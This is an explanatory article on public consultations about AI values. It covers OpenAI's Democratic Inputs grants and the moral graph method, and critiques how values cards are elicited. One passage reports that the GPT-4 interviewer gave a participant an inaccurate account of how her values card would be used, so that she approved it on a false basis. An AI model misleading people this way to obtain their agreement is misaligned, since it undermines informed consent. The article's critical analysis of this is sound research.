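# Asking the Public Which Values AI Should Follow in Particular Situations: Moral Graphs and OpenAI's Democratic Inputs Projects

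## Why an agreed principle does not settle what an AI should say

Companies that build conversational AI systems decide how those systems answer contested questions, and since 2023 a few have asked the public to help decide. These consultations often collect principles, short general statements that many people can endorse, such as that an AI should be unbiased. Others ask participants about particular situations, such as what matters when a person in distress asks for advice, or which answer to a given request is right. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, funded several of these designs through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The best known came from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, and produces a "moral graph", a map of which values participants consider wiser than others in a given context.

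Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried that method with 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot. In one, a user who calls herself "a Christian girl" writes that she is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.

Suppose the chatbot has to follow the principle that an AI "should remain unbiased and state only proven facts", which won support in Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 exercise in which members of the public voted on rules for an AI model. One reply that fits this principle sets out the user's medical options, the law where she lives and the nearest clinics and counselling services, adds that the choice is hers, and leaves religion out. Another reply that fits it treats her faith as part of the question, describes what her church and other churches teach, and suggests that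 she talk to an older woman she trusts before deciding anything.

Neither reply tells her whether to have the abortion, and neither requires a false or doubtful claim. Someone who prefers the clinical reply will call the other biased for steering her towards religious authority. Someone who prefers the religious reply will say that leaving out a Christian's church is also biased. The chatbot cannot satisfy both critics, because it must either mention her church or leave it out.

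Using a principle about autonomy instead does not help much. The clinical reply respects her autonomy by not pushing anyone else's agenda. But a defender of the religious reply can argue that her choice would be more fully her own if she first heard from people with more experience. In the moral graph study, some participants wanted the chatbot to encourage her to choose for herself without imposing an agenda, and some wanted it to help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. Klingefjord and colleagues classify the first view under freedom and agency and the second under authority and tradition.

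The principle rules out replies that condemn her or invent medical risks. But people argue about the replies that reasonable people would defend, and the principle does not settle which of those the AI should give.

The *abstraction gap* is the distance between a principle the public endorses and a rule definite enough to settle what an AI system does in a given case. Such an *operational rule* is specific enough that different people or models applying it to the same case mostly reach the same result, though no wording removes interpretation altogether. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, lists what a clear principle can leave open: which features of the situation count, what the principle requires there, and how much it weighs against competing considerations. In the abortion case, this leaves unclear whether the user's faith is a relevant fact, whether silence about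 religion is neutral, and whether staying neutral outranks being useful to someone who has asked for advice.

Vagueness is also hard to remove because it is politically useful. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that ambiguous drafting helps legislators reach consensus, because each can read a preferred meaning into the text. A consultation that selects statements for broad support probably rewards vagueness too. Klingefjord and colleagues, who were arguing for a rival method, give an extreme example from the Collective Constitutional AI results: an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

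### How written guidance reaches a model

A developer can apply guidance to a language model in several ways, which differ in who or what interprets the guidance.

The simplest way to give a model guidance is prompting, in which the developer puts the guidance before the user's message and the model interprets it each time it writes a reply. Training has a more lasting effect. In supervised fine-tuning, people interpret the guidance by writing example replies, and the developer trains the model further to imitate those replies.

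In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to give every reply a score, r. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual assumption that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73 per cent. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Because the reward model learns only from which reply won, a rater who chose the clinical answer for its accuracy and a rater who chose it out of dislike for churches contribute identical training data.

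Constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic, replaces many human raters with a model that chooses which of two replies better fits a written principle. For each comparison, the model draws one principle at random from a list. The principles therefore have no stated order of priority, and the order that emerges depends on how the model interprets the wording of each one.

Developers now also keep much longer documents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's published specification of model behaviour as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. A longer document gives more guidance, but whoever rates a reply against it still has to interpret it.

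### How often readers of the same rule disagree

He and colleagues measured how often AI models disagree about whether a reply follows a rule. They took 56 rules from the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and rewrote each as a plain requirement. Then they gave 1,000 real chatbot conversations to five openly available models of 27 to 70 billion parameters and asked whether the reply in each conversation met each requirement. For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models disagreed on more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring the reply to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, they disagreed on over 85 per cent.

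Unanimity is a strict standard because a single dissenter breaks it. Many everyday conversations also have little to do with humanity's benefit, so some of the disagreement is likely about whether a reply about a recipe, for example, meets such a rule or merely doesn't break it. But the problem remains with stronger models and a more detailed text. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three frontier models checked replies against OpenAI's specification and reached only moderate agreement. In some of the hardest cases, very different replies all passed.

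A list of several principles brings a further difficulty, because they can pull apart. Buyl and colleagues took 21 of the statements that seeded the Collective Constitutional AI exercise and applied them to pairs of replies from two public collections of human ratings. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

- consensus, where at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other;
- conflict, where at least two principles favour different replies;
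- indifference, where no principle favours either.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In these pairs, and wherever the principles favoured neither reply, raters relied on their own judgment. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion". Even when the principles agreed, raters in Anthropic's collection of harmlessness ratings chose against them 28.9 per cent of the time. However, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which reply each principle favoured, so some of these "arbitrary" choices may just be people reading a principle differently from GPT-4o.

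The same paper argues that adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but tends to produce more conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces the conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. This tradeoff is relevant to every design tied to particular situations. A rule about Christian teenagers who ask about abortion, for example, may settle that request well but not help answer a father whose son will not do his homework.

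### Narrowing the gap, or moving the judgment

*Drafter judgment* refers to choices that shape the outcome but are made by the people who design the process, write its prompts or word its output, rather than by participants. Collective Constitutional AI offers a small example. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, reports that the organisers selected guidelines by public vote, then grouped them by hand and rewrote them as principles. The model therefore trained on different sentences from those the public had voted on.

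Moving a consultation from general principles to particular situations can *narrow* the gap, meaning that people or models working separately from the same guidance agree more often about what to do. It can also *relocate* judgment, meaning that someone makes equally important choices elsewhere in the process, such as in the prompt that steers an interview, the list of situations or the formula that ranks the answers. Razeghi identifies similar places in ordinary training, including the instructions to raters, the rules for breaking ties and the procedure for combining judgments.

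He and colleagues used a small language model to reword five of the most disputed rules so that readers would disagree less. They measured disagreement as entropy, D = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of readers who reach each verdict. With a yes-or-no verdict and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The readers were a single model given twelve different instructions for interpreting a rule, adapted from the canons that judges use for statutes. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The reworded version only requires that replies not "promote or condone" them. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

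Measured by agreement, that is a large gain. Yet a reply that recounts a medieval interrogation without comment arguably breaks the old rule but not the new one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewordings saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a duty to oppose something is different from a duty not to endorse it. Part of the gain may also come from easy cases. Almost no ordinary conversation promotes torture, so readers of the new rule can agree about thousands of replies to which it makes no difference. Agreement matters most where people would otherwise have disagreed about the reply.

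He and colleagues also lowered disagreement without changing the rules, by telling all five judging models to read a rule in the same way, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules they tested, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. An instruction like this can change the verdict on a reply even when the text the public endorsed stays the same.

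Leaving judgment to the stage where a principle is applied is sometimes acceptable. Courts routinely exercise discretion, and Razeghi observes that legal systems accept it as long as it is structured, justified and open to review. It becomes a problem when participants believe they made a decision that was in fact made in an unpublished prompt.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that people cannot reliably predict from vague principles what a model will do in a new context. Drawing on the common law, he says developers should add a body of human decisions on concrete cases, from varied settings and cultures, to show what the principles mean. Several of the teams OpenAI funded had already tried a similar approach.

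### OpenAI's grant programme

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI*, published on 25 May 2023, announced that the company's nonprofit arm would award ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. The announcement defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by transparent means. Each team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October and release its code under an open licence.

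OpenAI set part of the agenda by listing eight policy questions, such as when an assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice and how it should answer questions about the views of public figures. Teams could also write their own. OpenAI asked for questions that needed more than a yes or no answer. The results did not bind the company, and OpenAI wrote that the specific answers mattered less than better methods for getting them.

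OpenAI's grant program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams with members from 12 countries. OpenAI published the outcome and some general lessons in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* on 16 January 2024.

Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI gave no figures for how much they changed, but sensibly concluded that a process should either reach views that are harder to change or run often enough to detect the changes. Such changes matter more for detailed rules than for vague ones, because someone who changes her mind about how a chatbot should discuss abortion can still endorse "be unbiased" without noticing any inconsistency.

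Recruitment was another weak point. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behave. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor access to digital tools. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, gathered its groups, but speech-recognition software transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon badly. Some participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy, and wanted to know when and how a process used it. Nearly all the projects used AI, whether for chat interfaces, transcription or summarising opinions.

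The table draws on that account and on the project descriptions in the code repository that OpenAI (2023) set up for the teams.

| Project | What participants produced |
|---|---|
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Values cards (short records of what a person attends to when choosing) and judgments of which value is wiser |
| Case Law for AI Policy | Judgments on example cases, with the considerations that experts thought relevant |
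| Collective Dialogues for Democratic Policy Development | Opinions and votes on the clauses of a written policy |
| Aligned (Energize.AI) | Guidelines for AI models, selected by an algorithm of the "community notes" type |
| Generative Social Choice | Free-text opinions, condensed into a short slate of representative statements |
| Inclusive.AI | Statements, and votes that show strength of feeling through tokens |
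| Deliberation at Scale | Views from small-group video calls with an AI facilitator |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable (Rappler) | Views from linked online and in-person discussions |
| Recursive Public (vTaiwan and Chatham House) | Policy proposals with support across polarised groups |
| Ubuntu-AI | Designs and background information from African creative workers, in return for payment |

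Five of the ten projects bear on how an AI should act in a particular situation, some more directly than others. Democratic Fine-Tuning collects values for responding to one request, and the Case Law team asks for judgments on cases. Collective Dialogues and Aligned work with written policies and guidelines, which are more general than a case but can be specific enough to test against one. Generative Social Choice is borderline. It produces a slate of statements that a model could in principle follow, but its main contribution is a mathematical guarantee that the slate represents the people who wrote in. The other five projects are mainly about who takes part, how they talk and vote, and what they get in return. Those questions affect whether a consultation is fair, but answering them would not determine which reply a chatbot should send to the girl who asked about abortion.

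## Choosing the situations people are asked about

Before a process can ask the public about particular situations, its designers have to list them. Participants can disagree about anything on the list, but they don't get to decide which situations are left off it. The designers also have to describe each situation generally enough for a model to recognise it when it comes up later, because users won't send exactly the same message.

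Klingefjord and colleagues call each situation on their list a *scenario*, meaning one where it is unclear how a language model should behave. Their moral graph study used three. One was the Christian girl's question about abortion. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old son behave, because he spends all his time at the computer instead of doing his homework. In the third, a user asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Each participant picked one scenario, and a chatbot interviewed them about it.

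The team wanted to know whether people who disagree about abortion could still agree on what a chatbot should consider when someone asks about it. Divisive questions are a hard test of this but a poor sample of what people ask. Two of the three questions come from American political disputes, and none is about work, money or friendship.

Letting participants pick also has a drawback. The 500 people matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, but those who picked the abortion question may not have. Some probably picked it because they had faced the decision themselves, which suits a method meant to draw on people's experience. Others may have picked it because they had a position to defend.

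The designers also ruled some situations out. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a post from August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute warns against using the process to decide who wins and who loses, because it depends on people finding a value that balances their concerns. This limit is broad, since even the homework scenario contains a conflict of interest, and only the parent is in the chat.

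### One conversation under two descriptions

A *moral context* is a short phrase naming a morally relevant aspect of a scenario, such as "when advising someone in distress". A language model wrote these phrases from the scenarios. The graph groups participants' judgments about which value is wiser by moral context, so the wording of the phrase determines where a judgment can apply later.

The institute's first design attached each judgment to the user's message itself rather than to such a phrase, and proposed reusing the judgment for "morally similar" messages. The designers suspected that existing models could judge this similarity well. By October 2023, in *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute was using contexts such as "when the user has a decision to make". The change lets one judgment guide many conversations but makes the wording of the phrase important.

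Suppose the girl adds that she has not slept for two days and is afraid of what her pastor would think. A model could classify the conversation as "when advising someone in distress". The leading values card for that situation might list signs of panic and people who could be with her tonight. A model following that card would ask how she is coping and leave the decision for later.

The same conversation could also be filed under "when someone asks for religious guidance". The study's winning card about religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which calls for the chatbot to consider a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. A chatbot following that card would ask her what she believes and whether she has prayed about it.

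Either description is defensible, but the girl never asked for religious guidance. She said she was a Christian and asked what to do. The second description treats her faith as part of the question, and defenders of the clinical and religious replies disagreed about whether it was. The language model's choice of context settles that disagreement, and every later step can follow the participants' judgments faithfully without revisiting it.

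The tradeoff between precision and coverage that Buyl and colleagues described for principles also applies to contexts. If a context is as broad as "when giving advice", a value that people thought wise for homework could end up guiding a reply about abortion.

Narrow contexts also mean fewer judgments about each one. Each person in the study judged three pairs of values, so 500 people could give at most 1,500 judgments, or about 500 for each of the three scenarios if divided evenly. The institute hoped to build a larger graph from 100 scenarios. With the same 500 people, each scenario would get about 15 judgments, divided among all its contexts and pairs of values.

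The right breadth for a context probably differs from value to value. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) catalogued the values that Anthropic's Claude expressed in real conversations. Autonomy appeared as patient autonomy in healthcare, learner autonomy in education and team autonomy at work, while transparency varied less from task to task than any other value. A context that suits transparency could therefore be much too broad for autonomy.

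Participants could partly check the contexts, because the institute showed them the phrase describing the context when they voted. But the question they answered was about the two values, so their votes couldn't show whether they thought the phrase misdescribed the situation. One participant tried to set her own condition by approving a card called "Religious Adherence" only for conversations with fellow Christians, but values cards have no place for such a condition.

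Klingefjord and colleagues report that language models already extract moral contexts well, but give no measurement. One could check this by having several people and several models name the contexts of the same conversations, then counting how often a different name leads to a different card.

### Whether values carry over to other scenarios

Since no list can include every situation, the designers hoped that values from one scenario would apply in others. To test this, they showed each participant a mix of cards from the scenario that person had picked and cards from the other two, and asked which were wise to apply in the picked scenario. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2 per cent of the times they saw them, and cards from the other scenarios 38.3 per cent. The team took these near-identical rates as evidence that the values generalise, reasoning that otherwise people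 would choose only cards written for their own scenario.

The same figures could also arise because vague cards suit every scenario. "Help the user make a good choice" would suit the girl and the parent equally well but give the chatbot very little guidance on how to respond to either. If most cards were this vague, participants would choose them equally often whichever scenario they came from, and moving from principles to cards would not have closed the abstraction gap.

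Participants picked 38 per cent of the cards they saw, so the cards were not so bland that people accepted all of them. But this rate may only reflect the task. Each participant saw six cards, so it means that people picked two or three, which is a natural number to pick when asked which of six values are wise.

The way the software chose which cards to display creates a further problem. It took the 12 cards with the highest share of votes and the 12 newest, then displayed the six most similar to the participant's own card, measured by embedding distance (a comparison of numerical representations of the texts' meaning). A parent whose own card was about sparking a child's curiosity would therefore have seen mostly cards about curiosity and growth, whichever scenario they came from, and seldom one about describing weapons precisely. Because the test compared cards from a participant's own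 scenario with the cards from other scenarios that most resembled the participant's own card, it cannot show how well a typical card carries over to other scenarios.

Chance could also hide a small difference. If all 500 participants saw six cards, and a third of those came from their own scenario, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.38 × 0.62 × (1/1,000 + 1/2,000)), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of three points. The result is still evidence against a strong preference for cards from the same scenario, at least among the cards that people saw. But the published rates pool all three scenarios, and it would be less surprising for values to carry over between the two requests for advice than from either of them to the factual question about weapons.

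A better test would draw cards at random, in equal numbers from each scenario. It would also include vague cards, such as "be helpful", and a request for which most of the values should be irrelevant, such as converting a recipe to metric units. If participants chose the study's cards for the recipe too, that would suggest the cards are generic.

But approval alone can't show which of the two explanations is right, because people can approve of a vague card as sincerely as a precise one. A researcher could test this by showing several people a card from the homework scenario and two replies to the girl, then asking each person separately which reply fits the card better. Most of them should pick the same reply if the value carries over, but they will split if the card is vague.

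Klingefjord and colleagues note that because a language model writes the cards, designers can tune how specific the cards are so that they generalise to new situations. A team could therefore also get a good transfer score by asking for vaguer cards.

### Other sources of situations

Developers can set the agenda themselves, as OpenAI did for its grant teams. Apart from the questions on public figures and professional advice, its 2023 list asked:

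- how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes;
- when, if ever, it should offer emotional support;
- whether models should identify a person's race, gender, emotion or name from a photograph;
- whom an image model should depict when a user asks for "a CEO" or "a nurse";
- whether answers on subjects such as women's rights should change with local culture;
- which kinds of content, if any, developers should restrict.

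A developer knows which decisions it has to make, so answers to its questions are more likely to be useful to it. But it also decides which subjects to exclude. OpenAI limited the programme to model behaviour, partly because it could then compare a modified model with the original, and left out subjects such as economic impact and how to distribute the benefits of AI. Its questions were also too broad to describe particular situations. For example, it asked in which cases an assistant should offer emotional support, which left participants or the grant team to think of the cases.

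A community can also find the situations by using the system. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, piloted this with MIT students and a group of professionals from India. The researchers chose only the use, an educational assistant for history, and trained participants with examples from an unrelated subject to avoid steering them. Participants then chatted freely with the model, labelled the values they noticed in its replies, grouped their labels and discussed which mattered most. This produced a set of *axes*, dimensions along which a developer could evaluate or train a model for that use.

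The MIT students asked about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, the American South and the Middle East, while the Indian professionals asked about ancient civilisations, colonial rule and Kashmir. Both groups used the label "bias", but Soni and colleagues report that the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, and the MIT group racial and cultural framing. Some MIT participants also wrote "colonial bias" and "religious bias". A developer who treated "bias" as a single priority shared by both groups would have missed this difference in emphasis.

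The discussions also produced distinctions a designer might not think of. One participant said that an American pupil who asks about the first president should obviously hear about George Washington, but that a question about who invented printing needs an answer that goes beyond the West. Both are factual history questions, so a context such as "when teaching history" would cover both.

CALMA still depends partly on its designers. They chose which use of AI participants would consider, and the groups they recruited were not representative of any wider population. Early participants wrote labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and produced labels about values only after the designers revised the instruction they gave participants. An axis also does not specify how an AI should behave. Two people can agree that religious bias matters in a history tutor and still disagree about what it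 should tell a pupil about Kashmir.

Asking experts which features of a case matter, as the Case Law team did, gives a designer more control but turns up fewer unexpected features. Records of real use can supply situations that neither experts nor a panel would think of. Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for substantial interpretation. Claude models then identified 3,307 values in the replies. "Healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A designer could use such a catalogue to find the contexts in which a model already makes value judgments and ask the public about them.

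The catalogue does not show whether the public agrees with those judgments, and the labels come from Claude models assessing Claude. It also lacks rare situations, because the software protected users' privacy by discarding details that appeared in only one or a few conversations.

Companies hold most of the data that such studies need. Outside researchers often use WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chatbot conversations published with the users' consent. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes it as probably the best public source, but cautions that it does not represent all ChatGPT users and overrepresents heavy users. People who know that strangers may read their chats are also presumably less likely to ask about private matters such as an abortion.

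WildChat contains hard cases. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 of its opening requests and found a tension between values in a quarter of those that sought personal advice. A designer who samples only opening requests will miss tensions that emerge later, as when the girl mentions her pastor.

For their own experiments, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model write 1,501 scenarios, each built around two conflicting values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19. This method covers a broad range of conflicts between those values, including ones that users seldom raise, but it covers other values less well. Huang and colleagues found that practical and epistemic values, such as clarity and accuracy, made up over half of the values Claude expressed, and that few established lists of human values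 include epistemic ones. The question about the rioters' weapons is largely about accuracy, so a designer working from Schwartz's list might never have written it.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also proposed adding situations after training. Users who found a case that the new model handled badly would say which values they wished it had used, and the institute would update the graph. This would draw attention to actual failures, but only those that users notice. A parent can tell when homework advice has not worked, but a girl who receives only the address of a clinic, or only the advice to see her pastor, may never learn that the chatbot could have answered differently.

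## Turning what a participant says into a values card

After a participant picks a scenario, a chatbot asks what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people are not used to describing their values as things they pay attention to, and usually answer with goals, rules or slogans. Their method, moral graph elicitation, converts such an answer into a values card. The conversion depends on a theory of what a value is, and the card tends to omit anything that does not fit the theory.

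### What counts as a value

The theory comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who in 1977 described values as a kind of language for evaluating options, in which one option might look noble and another mundane. Klingefjord and colleagues take their first definition from him: values are criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Their example is someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend. The restaurant has to be open, but that matters only as a means to having dinner there. Whether it allows an intimate conversation matters to the person for its own sake, so only intimacy counts as a value. The researchers admit that this distinction is a bit vague and do not defend it at length.

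They then define values more precisely in terms of attention. Some researchers model a choice as a series of small decisions, and in each one the person uses some criterion to keep or drop an option. On this view, what people look at while they choose shows which criteria they are using. An *attentional policy* is one such criterion. It is *constitutive* if the person considers attending to it part of living well, and not only a way to get something else. The final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists these policies under a title and a short summary.

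Klingefjord and colleagues contrast this format with other ways of stating a view about the girl who is considering an abortion:

| Form | From one side | From the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan or rule | "Pro-choice" | Follow the word of the religious leader |
| Abstract word | Freedom, agency | Authority, tradition |
| Criterion on a card | Can I encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda? | Can I help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience? |

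Much of the method's promise depends on how the criteria differ from slogans. A slogan shows which side the speaker is on, and a word such as "freedom" could justify almost any reply. The criteria are easier to check, because a reader can see whether a reply suggests an older person she could talk to. One reply could also meet both criteria, by suggesting that she talk to an aunt she trusts but make the decision herself, whereas it would be hard for one reply to satisfy both slogans.

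The same format separates values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that all concern honesty:

- "Epistemic Humility" attends to doubts that arise from the limits of one's methods, and to the line between fact and speculation.
- "Honest Exchange" attends to precise phrasing that a listener will not misread, and to openings for the listener to share what they know.
- "Embodied Authenticity" attends to bodily sensations that show whether a speaker fully endorses the words.

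In a July 2024 talk on the method he developed with colleagues, Klingefjord told his audience to ignore a card's title and description, which a model generates. The attentional policies show whether two people hold the same value.

The cards would lead to different answers about the weapons of the January 6th rioters. A chatbot following "Epistemic Humility" would separate weapons documented in court records from those only rumoured. One following "Honest Exchange" might explain whether "weapons" covers flagpoles as well as guns. Both cards come closer than "be honest" to a rule a chatbot could apply. A chatbot could do very little with "Embodied Authenticity", because it has no body in which a word could feel wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they ask people which values they themselves would use in responding, while the best values for a language model may differ from the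 best values for a person, for example in therapy.

### The interview

GPT-4 conducted the interviews. Its opening message shows the scenario and asks participants what they think "should be considered in the response". This wording steers people away from giving verdicts. The Meaning Alignment Institute writes in *OpenAI x DFT* that people will always disagree about verdicts.

The chatbot then has four ways of moving from an answer to attentional policies:

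- **Similar choices.** It usually begins by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they are describing.
- **The underlying good.** If the participant gives a slogan or a rule, it can ask what they pay attention to when deciding that the rule is right, and what good thing the rule is there to enable.
- **The participant's history.** If they cannot answer, it can ask for a story about a time when they lived by this value or a similar one.
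- **Role models.** If they have no such story, it can ask about someone they admire for embodying the value, and what that person would attend to.

Suppose a participant who picked the homework scenario writes "take his computer away". The chatbot could ask what good that would do. If the participant replied that a child should know the pride of finishing something difficult, the card would list signs of that pride and leave out taking the computer away.

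Once the chatbot has some policies, it checks that they matter to the participant in themselves, not just as a means to something else. A separate prompt turns the policies into a values card, and the participant can ask for changes until satisfied. The whole process, including the later voting, took a median of 15 minutes.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants reached a card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". This shows that ordinary people can complete the interview, but it is weaker evidence that 97 per cent had a value of the kind Taylor describes, because the chatbot is prompted to keep asking questions until it can confidently write one down.

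Other research supports asking people for their reasons, which a vote on a statement such as "the AI should be unbiased" does not collect. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had language models interview 571 people in Germany about migration policy. The interviews brought out considerations that a comprehensive set of survey questions missed, and groups with similar attitudes sometimes understood migration in markedly different ways. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, ran a survey experiment with 1,800 Americans and found that follow-up questions from a chatbot led people to give more specific answers and explain their opinions more.

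However, Wuttke and colleagues told their interviewer to stay neutral and not to steer anyone towards a preferred answer. The moral graph interviewer also takes no side on abortion, but it has to end every conversation with a list of constitutive attentional policies.

A moral graph made with a different model might contain different cards, even if the participants and prompts were the same. Wuttke and colleagues had validated their prompts with GPT-4o, but when they tried them on the newer GPT-5, the interviewer lost focus and asked far too many questions, so they went back to GPT-4o.

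### Merging similar cards

Two people can describe the same value in different words, so the software merges cards that match. It keeps a pool of *canonical* cards, which starts empty. When an interview produces a new card, the software does not show it to the participant immediately. It first searches the pool for cards with similar attentional policies, comparing embeddings and ignoring the titles and summaries. A prompt then asks a language model whether any of these nearby cards expresses the same value. The answer is yes only if the pair meets four criteria:

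- Someone who followed one list of policies would attend to exactly the same things as someone who followed the other.
- A person who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- Both cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind the cards would regard any difference between the lists as an oversight and agree to correct both in the same way.

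If the model finds a match, the participant sees the canonical card and says how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise the new card joins the pool.

The criteria are strict, but most of them concern what people *would* notice, feel or agree to, and a language model predicts this. The final graph contained 85 cards, shared by 485 people (97 per cent of the 500 participants), or nearly six people per card on average. If every canonical card began with one person's interview, about 400 of those people ended up with a card that the model had first written for somebody else.

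Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95 per cent of participants felt the merged card represented them well, and they think adjustments could raise this to 99 per cent.

Barari and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about this figure. In one part of their experiment, the chatbot assigned each written answer to a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. Averaged over five questions, respondents confirmed about 95 per cent of the chatbot's categories, but independent coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only about 75 per cent. For the reasons people gave for their view of the economy, respondents confirmed 96 per cent and the coders agreed with 67 per cent. Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes.

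Respondents may also know better than a coder what they meant, but they chose "none of the above" less than 5 per cent of the time, while coders applied it to 10 to 40 per cent of answers. A values card is probably harder to check than a category, because it has several lines and people seldom object to being told they care about growth or wisdom. The 95 per cent approval could therefore include many poor matches.

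### From "Do what Jesus would want" to "Religious Adherence"

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one full interview, with the participant whose first answer about abortion scored as the most ideological in their analysis. She begins "Do what Jesus would want you to do", says that life is sacred and that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and concludes that the girl in the question would be committing murder.

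The interviewer replies that the participant seems to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings, and asks for a personal story. She instead argues that God forbade killing, that people in ancient times had ways to abort babies, and that God never exempted babies from the commandment. The interviewer does not follow up on this and asks about a difficult decision in which her faith guided her.

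She answers that she once thought she was pregnant while at college. She was already a Christian, but would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She has since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice.

The interviewer asks what she attends to in moments of reflection like this, and she says she thinks of how others would feel. She also recalls how scared she was at the time and says she did not fully consider the outcome of her actions. The interviewer then tells her that, when making decisions, she pays attention to her fear and worry, to other people's feelings and to the full outcomes of her actions. This summary turns parts of an episode she regrets into criteria she chooses by, and she does not correct it. She says that Christians should look to the Bible for guidance, and agrees when the interviewer asks whether doing so makes her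 more confident and more aligned with her values.

The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. Its four policies cover:

- situations in which the user's beliefs guide decisions;
- feelings of loyalty and blessing that come from adhering to religious principles;
- actions that align with the user's beliefs;
- consequences of not adhering to them.

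The card keeps her trust in religion as a guide. It leaves out the baby's soul and pain, the charge of murder, the commandment, the Bible, her concern for other people's feelings, and the story of how she changed her mind. It also includes loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned. The model may have added them, or the card may already have been in the pool because another participant had talked about them.

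These omissions affect what a chatbot would do. If the girl's church accepts abortion in some circumstances, a chatbot following this card would help her act on that teaching, even though the participant called abortion murder. The card is also hardly more specific than the rule "follow your religion". A policy of attending to actions that align with the user's beliefs is close to nebulous, although Klingefjord and colleagues claim that attentional policies are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid".

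The participant noticed a related problem. When the interviewer asked whether the card was accurate, she said yes, as long as the person was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The interviewer answered that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but she still said no. It then explained that the purpose was to learn how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, and asked again. She replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the interviewer thanked her for submitting her value, but the printed card doesn't include that condition.

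The interviewer's explanation was wrong. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the goal was a single fine-tuned model for Republicans, Democrats and people of every culture. The chatbot probably improvised the explanation to answer an unexpected objection. But her approval depended on it, and the graph now contains a general value that she had accepted only for Christians. The study did not train a model, so the card affected no users. In a deployed system, a mistake like this would mean that participants had consented to something other than what the developer did.

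This is only one transcript, and Klingefjord and colleagues chose it to show how well the method handles ideological answers. But some of its faults are common in interviews led by language models. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) coded all 428 turns that a voice interviewer took in conversations with 15 students. Only 4.9 per cent of them mainly asked for an example or more detail. The researchers had told the interviewer to ask one question at a time, but 28.7 per cent of the turns with a question had more than one. Its acknowledgments were also often evaluative instead of neutral.

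The moral graph interviewer pressed for detail more persistently than that. But after the opening message, it asked two questions in six of the nine turns where it asked any. None of the questions was about the baby, the participant's main concern from the start.

### Whether every rule has a value beneath it

The institute calls slogans and rules "ideological commitments", and its chatbot looks for the value that led someone to adopt them. In its examples, "Talk to the local religious leader" may come from a belief that the girl should have wise mentors, and "Her body, her choice" from recognising that people have to live with their decisions. If so, people with opposite slogans might share the same values.

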